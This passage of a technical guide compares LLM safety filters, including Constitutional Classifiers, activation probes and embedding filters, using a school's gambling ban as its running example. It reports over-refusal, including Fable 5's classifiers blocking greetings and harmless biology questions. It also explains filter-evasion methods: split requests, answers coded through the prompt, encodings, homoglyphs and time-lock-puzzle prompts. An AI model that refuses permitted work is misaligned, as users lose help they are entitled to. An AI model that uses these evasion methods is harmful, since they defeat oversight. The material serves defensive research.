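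Developers can train an embedding model to tolerate odd spelling. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) trained a second network to give sentences with typing errors, internet slang, digits for letters, and missing or extra spaces the same embeddings that the original network gave the clean versions. The second network scored up to 11 times better than the original on artificially altered text and up to twice as well on real social media posts. Tao and colleagues got a smaller gain by adding misspelt examples to the training data. With a tenth of the characters replaced, their model kept 59% of its score instead of 52%.

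For homoglyphs, it's simpler to normalise a copy of the prompt and embed that, so that look-alikes in the table never reach the embedding model. Tao and colleagues expect this kind of cleaning to help embeddings more than it helps language models. If prompts are decoded and normalised first, an embedding filter should resist encoded text and homoglyphs as well as synonyms, translation and added gibberish. A request split up inside innocent text remains a problem because every word is already in its normal form, so cleaning changes nothing.

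## Filters that use the language model's own understanding: Constitutional Classifiers and probes

An embedding filter will probably treat a pupil who asks how to stop going to the casino the same as one who asks how to start. A teacher would distinguish them by what each pupil wants, and could write that distinction as a rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trains filters from rules of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of a filter that should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

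### From written rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the list of rules a constitution. Half of it describes what users may ask, and the other half describes what the filter should block. In their constitution for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side and purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. The school's might look like this:

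| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Probability exercises set in a casino | Recommending a casino or betting site |
| Advice on giving up gambling | Explaining how to place a bet |
| The history of gambling laws | Tips for betting on real matches |

The permitted side is essential for keeping refusals down, because it supplies harmless examples that come close to the forbidden ones.

A language model then writes the training data, producing many prompts and answers for each rule. Sharma and colleagues use a model that hasn't been trained to refuse, since an ordinary one would refuse to write many of the forbidden examples. Each example is labeled according to the rule it was written for, so nobody has to label thousands of prompts by hand. The school could generate hundreds of pairs about starting and stopping.

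The researchers then expand the set of examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. Each altered version keeps the original's label, so the classifier trains on the same alterations that defeat word lists. Another language model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, including attacks that run over several messages. Outside contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts. The classifier generally became more robust as the researchers added training data and more kinds of alteration.

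Constitutional Classifiers also became more robust as they got larger. They are language models, and those in the first prototype were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, with extra training. A filter that large can probably understand most disguised prompts that the protected model can, but a small one like Prompt Guard can't.

One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer token by token as the model writes it. The prompt classifier also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the answer classifier doesn't receive the prompt and couldn't decipher a coded answer.

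### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype by red teaming, or inviting people to try to break it to find its weaknesses. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best attempts mostly reworded the questions to look innocent or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader.

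However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical. An improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a much longer list of permitted topics. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations). The increase wasn't statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports that they cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

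Human attackers did better in a public trial in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make a guarded system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got it to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants got instant feedback on whether an answer was harmful enough to count, which a real attacker wouldn't get.

In a sample of the red teamers' prompts to the prototype, 14% of the attacks succeeded when the model's own refusals were the only defense. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% is probably so low because the red teamers had often changed their questions to get past the filter, and the changed questions no longer produced harmful answers.

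### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in using separate classifiers. First, a prompt can scatter a request across a long harmless text for the model to reassemble, much like the split requests that got past *Reflex-Guard*. Second, a prompt can set up a code for the answer. For example, if "library" stands for "casino", an answer about the best library in town looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't received the prompt.

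These tricks make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but under two such attacks it answered 49% and 32.3% correctly. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find a method that weakens the model less.

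Their solution is an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, like any input filter. If the prompt passes, the classifier then checks the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. This helps with codes because the prompt contains the key. It also helps with scattered requests because the model often starts its answer by putting the pieces together.

The cost rose by about 50% because a larger classifier now checks every answer. The exchange classifier also saves less than an input filter does, because the operator has already paid to generate the beginning of any answer it stops.

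### Reusing the model's own computation

A probe gets much of the same information with far less computation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a new list of numbers, called activations, which also reflect the tokens before it. The model already computes these activations to choose its next token, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses logistic regression, as Ahmed and colleagues did with embeddings, to turn a weighted sum of the activations into a score.

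An embedding filter has to run a second network to compute its embeddings, while a probe uses activations that the protected model computes anyway. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

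Training the probe is harder than running it. It has to give a score after every token, but each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A chat about gambling may begin with "Hello, can you help me?", and so may a chat about fractions. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that greeting as half harmful. The researchers avoid this by giving tokens unequal weight in training. If *z* is the probe's total before it becomes a score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of token *t* is

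$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

Suppose the greeting has an average score of −2 and a later question about betting has 3. Then $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and $e^{3} \approx 20.1$, so the betting question gets over 99% of the weight and the greeting can keep its harmless score. In a harmless chat, the same formula gives most of the weight to any confident false alarm, so training corrects it strongly.

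Averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering a block. For example, with a window of four tokens instead of 16, totals of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which counts as harmless.

On about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers, the probe stopped almost as many jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with both set to block 0.1% of ordinary chats. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to the classifier, an arrangement called a cascade.

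Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
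| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is beyond doubt. Anthropic puts the final system's added cost at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but Cunningham and colleagues found that separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two designs that used only exchange classifiers refused even less than the final design. Most of the 87% drop must therefore have another cause, such as different thresholds or a different way of counting.

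The security figures are based on very few successful attacks. If separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, a result favouring the exchange classifier at least this strongly would occur by chance about one time in four. For the final system, the figure is about one in seven. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two exchange classifiers, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

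At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the school would wrongly block about one prompt every two weeks. The rate would probably be higher for a ban on gambling. Few Claude.ai users ask anything close to a question about weapons, but probability homework is full of dice, cards and roulette wheels.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google uses probes in its language model, Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These probes check only the prompt, so they work as input filters, but the main model has to process the prompt before they can score it. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions for classifying prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8% of the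 total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash improved accuracy further.

Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short request in a long document, just as averaging missed "casino" among the tokens for long division. If 20 neighbouring tokens each score 5 and the other 1,980 each score −3, the average is −2.92. One of the Google team's designs instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which here is 5. Designs like this helped with long prompts, but none of the team's techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the filter.

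A school that rents a company's model can't add its own probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. Even a company with access needs a new probe for each model and each set of rules. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives the goal of building probes that accept a written description of what to detect, but its own probe still implements one fixed policy for one model.

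### Do probes catch what the model fails to refuse?

Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal activations. If so, a probe should catch harmful prompts that the model itself would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this prediction in October 2026 on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*).

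They used 2,248 prompts whose wording makes harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts use slang, misspellings, persuasive excuses or jailbreak tactics. The 536 harmless ones contain alarming words or have the form of a jailbreak. One harmless prompt asks for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay, which a homework chatbot should allow.

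The study treats the model's own refusals as a filter. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the 536 harmless ones, or about 24. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

They tried 38 ways of turning activations into a score. One compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. It is called Latent Guard but is unrelated to the image-prompt filter of that name. Each method used activations from either the last token of the user's request or the last token of the fixed formatting between the request and the model's reply.

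| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate safety classifier | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the request, the linear probe caught no more than the refusals did. It also did no better than a classifier trained on the same examples using embeddings from a small separate model.

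Latent Guard caught 44% when applied just before the reply, but Mishra and colleagues show that it was mostly measuring whether the model was about to refuse. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. The prompt is equally harmful in both cases, so a measure of harm should give it a similar score in both models, while a measure of upcoming refusal should be higher in the model that refuses. Their statistic for this is 0 if all models have the same score, and it was 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.42 just before the reply, while every method applied at the end of the request scored 0.15 or less. All the methods that clearly beat the refusals scored at least 0.25.

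A monitor that copies the model's decision can't catch a prompt the model shows no tendency to refuse. The size of the gain is also doubtful. Within a typical model it was seven percentage points. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the study had counted as answers found just 13 that gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

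Activations did have an advantage on harmless prompts with alarming words. When the researchers set the threshold using only those prompts, probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak form, compared with 4% for the refusals.

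The study is compatible with the results from Anthropic and Google. Their probes combine scores from many tokens, and Anthropic's also covers the model's answer, while Mishra and colleagues tested one token at a time. Larger models and a better count of refusals could also change the result, although a better count would probably make the refusals look stronger. The study does undermine the general argument that activations contain an independent judgement of harm that any probe can extract. In this study, a separately trained classifier such as Llama Guard 3 looks like the better choice for checking the model's decision, though its training data may have included some of the public test prompts.

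### False positives in 2026

A filter's rules can cause far more false positives than its technique does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company judged the model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model instead of being refused, so a user asking about lab results would still get an answer.

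Users complained at once. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) reported that the model was refusing harmless requests, including a simple greeting. Anthropic had warned of this and said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many prompts, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if sessions averaged 20 prompts and one session in 20 had a single block, 0.25% of prompts would be blocked, five times the rate for Sonnet 4.5.

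By early August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

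For cyberattacks, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Professional security testers do much of the high-risk work legitimately, with the system owner's permission. The prompt often doesn't show whether the user has permission, so better training can't fully separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. Anthropic chose to block the whole high-risk group, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. OpenAI's filters, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, start with an even broader check for sensitive subjects such as biology, but this check only determines which texts go to a classifier that uses more compute.

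Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping to develop rival language models, which at first worked without telling users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that false positives might increase as it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic says it charges users for a prompt blocked before any answer if the reason is biology, rival model development or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

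### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Better rules and more examples can correct many of these mistakes. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models, no amount of training is enough if the filter has much less computing power than the model.

The proof depends on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable to a group of programs if no program in the group can tell which source a prompt came from noticeably better than by tossing a coin. For a filter, this means

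$$|\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}| \approx 0$$

A filter that passes 98% of the harmless prompts would also pass about 98% of the harmful ones.

According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for that model such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter's designers may experiment with the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it runs.

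The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but impossible to solve without a long calculation. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver might start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, and the last one, 16, is the solution.

The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which gives a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives $2^{1{,}024}$, and for these two primes the remainders repeat every $(7-1) \times (11-1) = 60$ powers. Since $1{,}024 = 17 \times 60 + 4$, the solution is $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe that nobody else can find the shortcut in a reasonable time. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The maker can therefore choose a number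 of squarings that the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted text in an ordinary-looking prompt. For example, the attacker could start with a program that writes harmless homework questions and tosses a coin whenever two wordings are equally good, such as "Hi" or "Hello". The attacker replaces the coin tosses with the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. Ball and colleagues convert the puzzle into a form that looks random to any program too slow to solve it. This step also relies on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. To such a program, the prompt then looks like any other homework question.

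The model in the proof recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. The filter could follow the same steps, but it would run out of time while solving the puzzle. The harmless prompts have to vary enough for their wording to encode the digits. If pupils only ever sent the same ten questions, there would be too few wordings to do this.

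A second theorem covers output filters, even ones with more computing time than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It doesn't apply to a list of betting tips, which is easy to recognise.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to follow hidden instructions. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model does this, or how often a real filter would face such a prompt. Filters can still be useful, because most people who ask about casinos don't encrypt the question. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with as much computing power as the model, or probes, which use the model's internals, so it leaves open whether a probe would catch the hidden instruction.

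The researchers' experiments are closer to everyday practice. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five simple ways, between 66% and 88% got past. These encodings exploit the same gap in computing power. But unlike the prompts in the theorem, many encoded prompts look odd, so a check that takes little compute, such as measuring characters per token, may catch them.

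## Misses, false positives and cost side by side

Counting characters per token can catch an encoded prompt that a much larger classifier misses, but it can't detect a paraphrase. Every other kind of filter has gaps too. In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the filter works.

| Filter | Paraphrase | Fragmentation | Homoglyphs | Typical false positives | Cost |
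|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Misses nearly all synonyms (M) | Misses broken words and split requests (I) | Misses them (I) | Other uses of a listed word; 21–39% of harmless captions with long substring lists (M) | Under 1 ms (M) |
| Normalised word list | Misses nearly all synonyms (I) | Finds words it can rejoin, misses split requests (I) | Repairs 62–98% of look-alikes, depending on the table (M) | The same, plus some foreign words (I) | About 0.1 ms more (M) |
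| Token statistics | Misses it (I) | Finds runs of single letters, misses split requests (I) | Can miss a single look-alike (I) | 0.6–12% with perplexity (M); probably code and mathematics with characters per token (I) | Almost nothing for characters per token, a model run for perplexity (I) |
| Spelling-tolerant classifier | Catches wording like its training examples (I) | Catches 93% of prompts with typos, digits and invisible characters (M); probably misses split requests (I) | Beats a tokenizer, but character attacks still succeed 45% of the time (M) | 0.8% in Gmail's test (M) | A few ms for the simplest (M) |
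| Embedding similarity | Catches 3–92% of attacks, depending on their likeness to stored examples (M) | Caught 0 of 60 split requests, even with a trained classifier (M) | Probably misses many (I) | 0.4–29% at similar thresholds (M); opposite requests in similar words (I) | About 40–55 ms (M) |
| Model-based classifier | Catches 34–97% of reworded requests (M) | Catches 57–98% of split requests (M) | Large models probably cope better than small ones (I) | From 0.05% of one company's traffic to 14% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics (M) | 20 ms to 7 s (M) |

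These figures come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the filters. The widest ranges are mostly in the last two rows, where the result depends heavily on the threshold and the test prompts. For embedding similarity, Frias found that the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs of texts that shared many words and pairs that shared few. No one can know in advance which kind of pair a filter will get.

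### Six filters on the same prompts

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a fairer comparison in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They took 417 harmful requests from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They then disguised the harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods and ran everything through six filters.

Three of the filters are OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and the first Prompt Guard. InjecGuard detects injected instructions, and its developers tried to reduce Prompt Guard's false alarms. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant answer and examines how training on that pair would change a language model's parameters. The last is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, which judges the text.

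The table gives results for checking the prompt alone, but the times cover checking both the prompt and the answer. The three columns of disguised requests come from attacks on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Filter | Harmless prompts blocked | Plain harmful requests caught | Split requests caught | Reworded requests caught | Requests encoded in a programming task caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 57% | 34% | 1% | 0.46 s |
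| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 62% | 92% | 39% | 0.03 s |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 34% | 85% | 100% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 10% | 3% | 0% | 40.7 s |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 7.2 s |

Prompt Guard blocked every harmless prompt, so its detection rates don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues still count it among the most effective filters. Their main finding, that at least one filter detects nearly every attack, would be true even if that filter blocked every prompt. The finding is informative only because o3 also caught nearly all the attacks, with far fewer false positives.

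GradSafe caught 97% of plainly worded harmful requests but flagged disguised ones less often than harmless prompts, so a filter should not be judged on plain requests alone.

InjecGuard's 100% on programming tasks is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't test harmless requests disguised the same way. The filter may flag anything that looks like that kind of program. Encoding is a common weakness, though. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 safety classifiers, also found them vulnerable to prompts in Base64 or a Caesar cipher.

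The paper's table gives the times in seconds, while its text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds must be right, since a reasoning model can't check a prompt in seven milliseconds. Each check by o3 cost $0.0096. At that price, the school would pay $9.60 a week for its 1,000 prompts, and a service with a million prompts a day would pay $9,600 a day. The paper lists no price for the other five.

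Times from different papers are only a rough guide. Prompt Guard took 219 milliseconds here, 92 in Meta's own test and 14 in a test by Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, also estimated what filters cost to rent. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and cost less than 20 cents per million prompts. A language model with two billion parameters, trained on the same examples, took 48.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor and cost $13.54 per million.

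The classifiers that need little compute also handled odd spelling better than the language model did. Majhi and colleagues added typing errors, digits in place of letters and invisible characters to their test prompts. A classifier that counts groups of three to five characters caught 93% of the harmful prompts, down from 95%, while the language model's detection rate fell from 97% to 56%.

### Harmless topics that filters block

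In Xin and colleagues' test, the filters most often blocked harmless prompts about physical harm, followed by those about privacy and sexual content. The blocked prompts included requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology had changed over recent decades and a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party, either of which a history teacher might set as homework. Although the filters are large models, they seem to react to particular words, much as a blocklist does.

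A few of the "harmless" prompts are debatable. One is a request for instructions for accessing a cash machine remotely, which a careful person might also block. The harmless set is also much harder to classify than everyday traffic because every prompt in it resembles a harmful one. For example, Llama Guard would probably block far fewer than 6% of pupils' questions about fractions.

False positives can be more common in specialist subjects. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested a classifier without special training on 238 harmless legal questions that contained sensitive words, such as whether posting a radical slogan would be a crime. The classifier blocked 85 of them, or 36%.

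### Four defences on two small models

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares four lightweight defences, only two of which are filters that block prompts. The keyword blacklist uses nine regular expressions. The perplexity-style filter adds up signs of oddness, such as special characters, encoded text and mixed languages, rather than calculating perplexity, and blocks the prompt if the total exceeds 20. The self-reminder is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. The paraphrasing defence has the model rewrite the prompt in its own words and then answer the new version.

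They tried each defence on 20 attacks, half of them obfuscated and half based on role-play:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Mistral-7B | Attacks that succeeded, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | – |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% | 0 of 10 |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% | not measured |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity-style filter | 50% | 45% | 0 of 10 |

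The zeros in the last column are very weak evidence, because a filter that blocked a quarter of all harmless prompts would still let ten in a row through about 6% of the time. The missing figure for the self-reminder matters more, since a model that has just read a warning about disguised requests may start refusing harmless ones.

The success rates are also uncertain because, with only 20 attacks, each one counts for five percentage points. The blacklist stopped only three more attacks on one model and four on the other, and the increase from 50% to 60% with paraphrasing is two attacks.

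The program that judged the answers also had a fault that can affect keyword blocklists. It searched each answer for a list of refusal phrases, but the list used straight apostrophes, so it could miss refusals from models that write curly ones. In the wider study, it counted at least 80 refusals as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. If the self-reminder changed how that model phrases its refusals, part of the drop from 45% to 5% could be due to this fault.

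A self-reminder is still worth trying because it adds only a few sentences to each request. The school could tell its chatbot not to discuss gambling and keep the input filter as well.

### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Half the prompts in Xin and colleagues' test were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If a service received a million prompts a day, 0.1% of them harmful, a filter that caught 95% of the harmful prompts would stop 950 a day and miss 50.

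| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 999,000 | 49,950 | about 500 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 66% |

At the higher rate, a person reviewing the blocked prompts would read about 53 harmless ones for every harmful one. Better detection would hardly help, because nearly all the blocked prompts come from the much larger harmless group. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, its precision would still be below 2%.

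An operator can usually lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but only if the filter's scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. A similar filter without written reasoning had more graded scores, which leave the operator room to adjust the threshold.

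The best filter therefore depends on how rare harmful prompts are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines these into an expected cost per prompt:

$$R = (1 - \pi)F + \pi\lambda M$$

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful, *F* is the false-positive rate, *M* is the share of harmful prompts the filter misses, and λ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. In the study's comparison, the choice with the lowest weighted error changed with π and λ.

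In Xin and colleagues' test on plain requests, Llama Guard missed 4% of harmful requests and blocked 6% of harmless ones, while o3 missed 1% and blocked 14%. If half the prompts are harmful, o3 is the better choice when a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one in a thousand is harmful, a miss has to be almost 2,700 times as bad, which it may well be when the request is catastrophic.

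One in twenty prompts at the school is about gambling. If two gambling filters had these error rates, the one with fewer misses would be worth choosing only if a miss were at least about 51 times as bad as a false alarm. Few teachers would accept blocking 51 homework questions to stop one question about casinos.

### What a cascade saves

Operators don't have to choose a single filter, because a cascade can combine two. If the cheap first filter takes 38 milliseconds and sends 6% of prompts to a second that takes 255, the average is

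$$38 + 0.06 \times 255 \approx 53 \text{ ms}$$

Ahmed and colleagues' embedding filter takes roughly 38 milliseconds of computing time, and they report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. With the overheads they measured in the complete program, the average would be closer to 70 milliseconds. Most users would never notice the second filter, but the 6% of prompts that go through both would take 293 milliseconds.

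A cascade saves the most compute when its first stage uses very little. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' designs, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per prompt as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 prompts, the first stage therefore uses as much compute as 33 runs of the second classifier, and the second stage adds 10 runs, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removed most of that stage's compute.

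### First stages that clear prompts

In the simplest cascade, the first stage allows most prompts through and sends the rest to the second. The cascade blocks a prompt only if both stages flag it, so the operator can tolerate many false positives from the first stage.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones, and the second, on its own, would block 97% and 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the rates multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains:

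$$0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 95\% \qquad 0.06 \times 0.01 = 0.06\%$$

On the service with a million prompts a day, this cascade would block 951 harmful prompts and about 600 harmless ones, a precision of 61%. The second filter alone would have a precision of 9%.

It is optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, since both may well block a harmless history question about bombs. If the second stage blocked 20% of the harmless prompts it received instead of 1%, the cascade would block about 12,000 a day and its precision would fall to 7%. *Agentic Security* warns especially against using one model for both stages with different instructions, which it calls "one detector with extra latency".

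The first stage also limits the detection rate of the whole cascade. In the example, it clears 2% of harmful prompts, which the second stage never sees, so the cascade can block at most 98%. Majhi and colleagues ran into this problem with GuardChain, which uses regular expressions first, then a classifier based on word counts, then a small neural network. The second stage blocks prompts that score above 0.65, clears those that score below 0.35 and passes the rest to the third.

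The paper reports a test of the cascade on 3,196 attacks from collections that the classifier hadn't trained on. The first two stages missed 2,307 of them. The paper describes all of these as cleared too confidently to reach the neural network, but it also reports that the network recovered 397, so the number that never reached it must be closer to 1,900, or 60% of the attacks. The cascade caught about 40% of the attacks, while the neural network alone caught 97.5%.

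The neural network was less impressive than this suggests, because its precision implies that it also blocked about 40 of the test's 100 harmless prompts. But the lightweight classifier's confidence was a poor guide to which prompts needed a second check. It gave low scores to attacks whose vocabulary it had never learned, when unfamiliar words should have made it less confident.

When the researchers widened the range of scores that count as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65, the cascade's F1 score on the unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573. Kramár and colleagues also use two thresholds for Google's probes, and the share of prompts that score between the two determines the extra computation.

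### First stages that only add blocks

A blocklist in front of a classifier often blocks every match and passes everything else to the classifier, so it can't lower the detection rate. But the classifier doesn't check the blocked prompts, so it can't correct the blocklist's false positives. If the list blocks 2% of harmless prompts and the classifier blocks 1% of the remainder, together they block 2.98% of harmless prompts.

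The regular expressions in GuardChain seem to have had this effect. On familiar kinds of prompts, the word-count classifier had an F1 score of 0.968 alone and 0.909 when the patterns ran first. If the patterns only added blocks, false positives must have risen from about 3% of harmless prompts to at least 18%. The score barely fell on disguised text, which fewer of the patterns matched.

The school could avoid this by sending prompts that contain "casino" to the classifier, instead of blocking them, to classify each as a probability exercise or not. Prompts without a match would go to the classifier too. Only blocklist entries with few innocent uses, such as the names of betting companies, would block a prompt outright.

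### Attacks adapted to the filter

Most of the jailbreaks in Xin and colleagues' test were designed to overcome a model's refusals, not to get past a filter. Some succeeded more than 90% of the time against an unfiltered model but produced prompts that a filter or a person could easily recognise. High detection rates on such attacks show how a filter performs against people who don't know it exists.

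Real attackers find out as soon as a filter blocks them, and they can try again. If the filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, attackers learn something from each block about what to change, so the attempts aren't independent.

Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity filter stopped the original computer-search attack almost every time but barely hindered a search that took the filter into account. Testing it only against the original attack would have made the filter look far more effective than it was.

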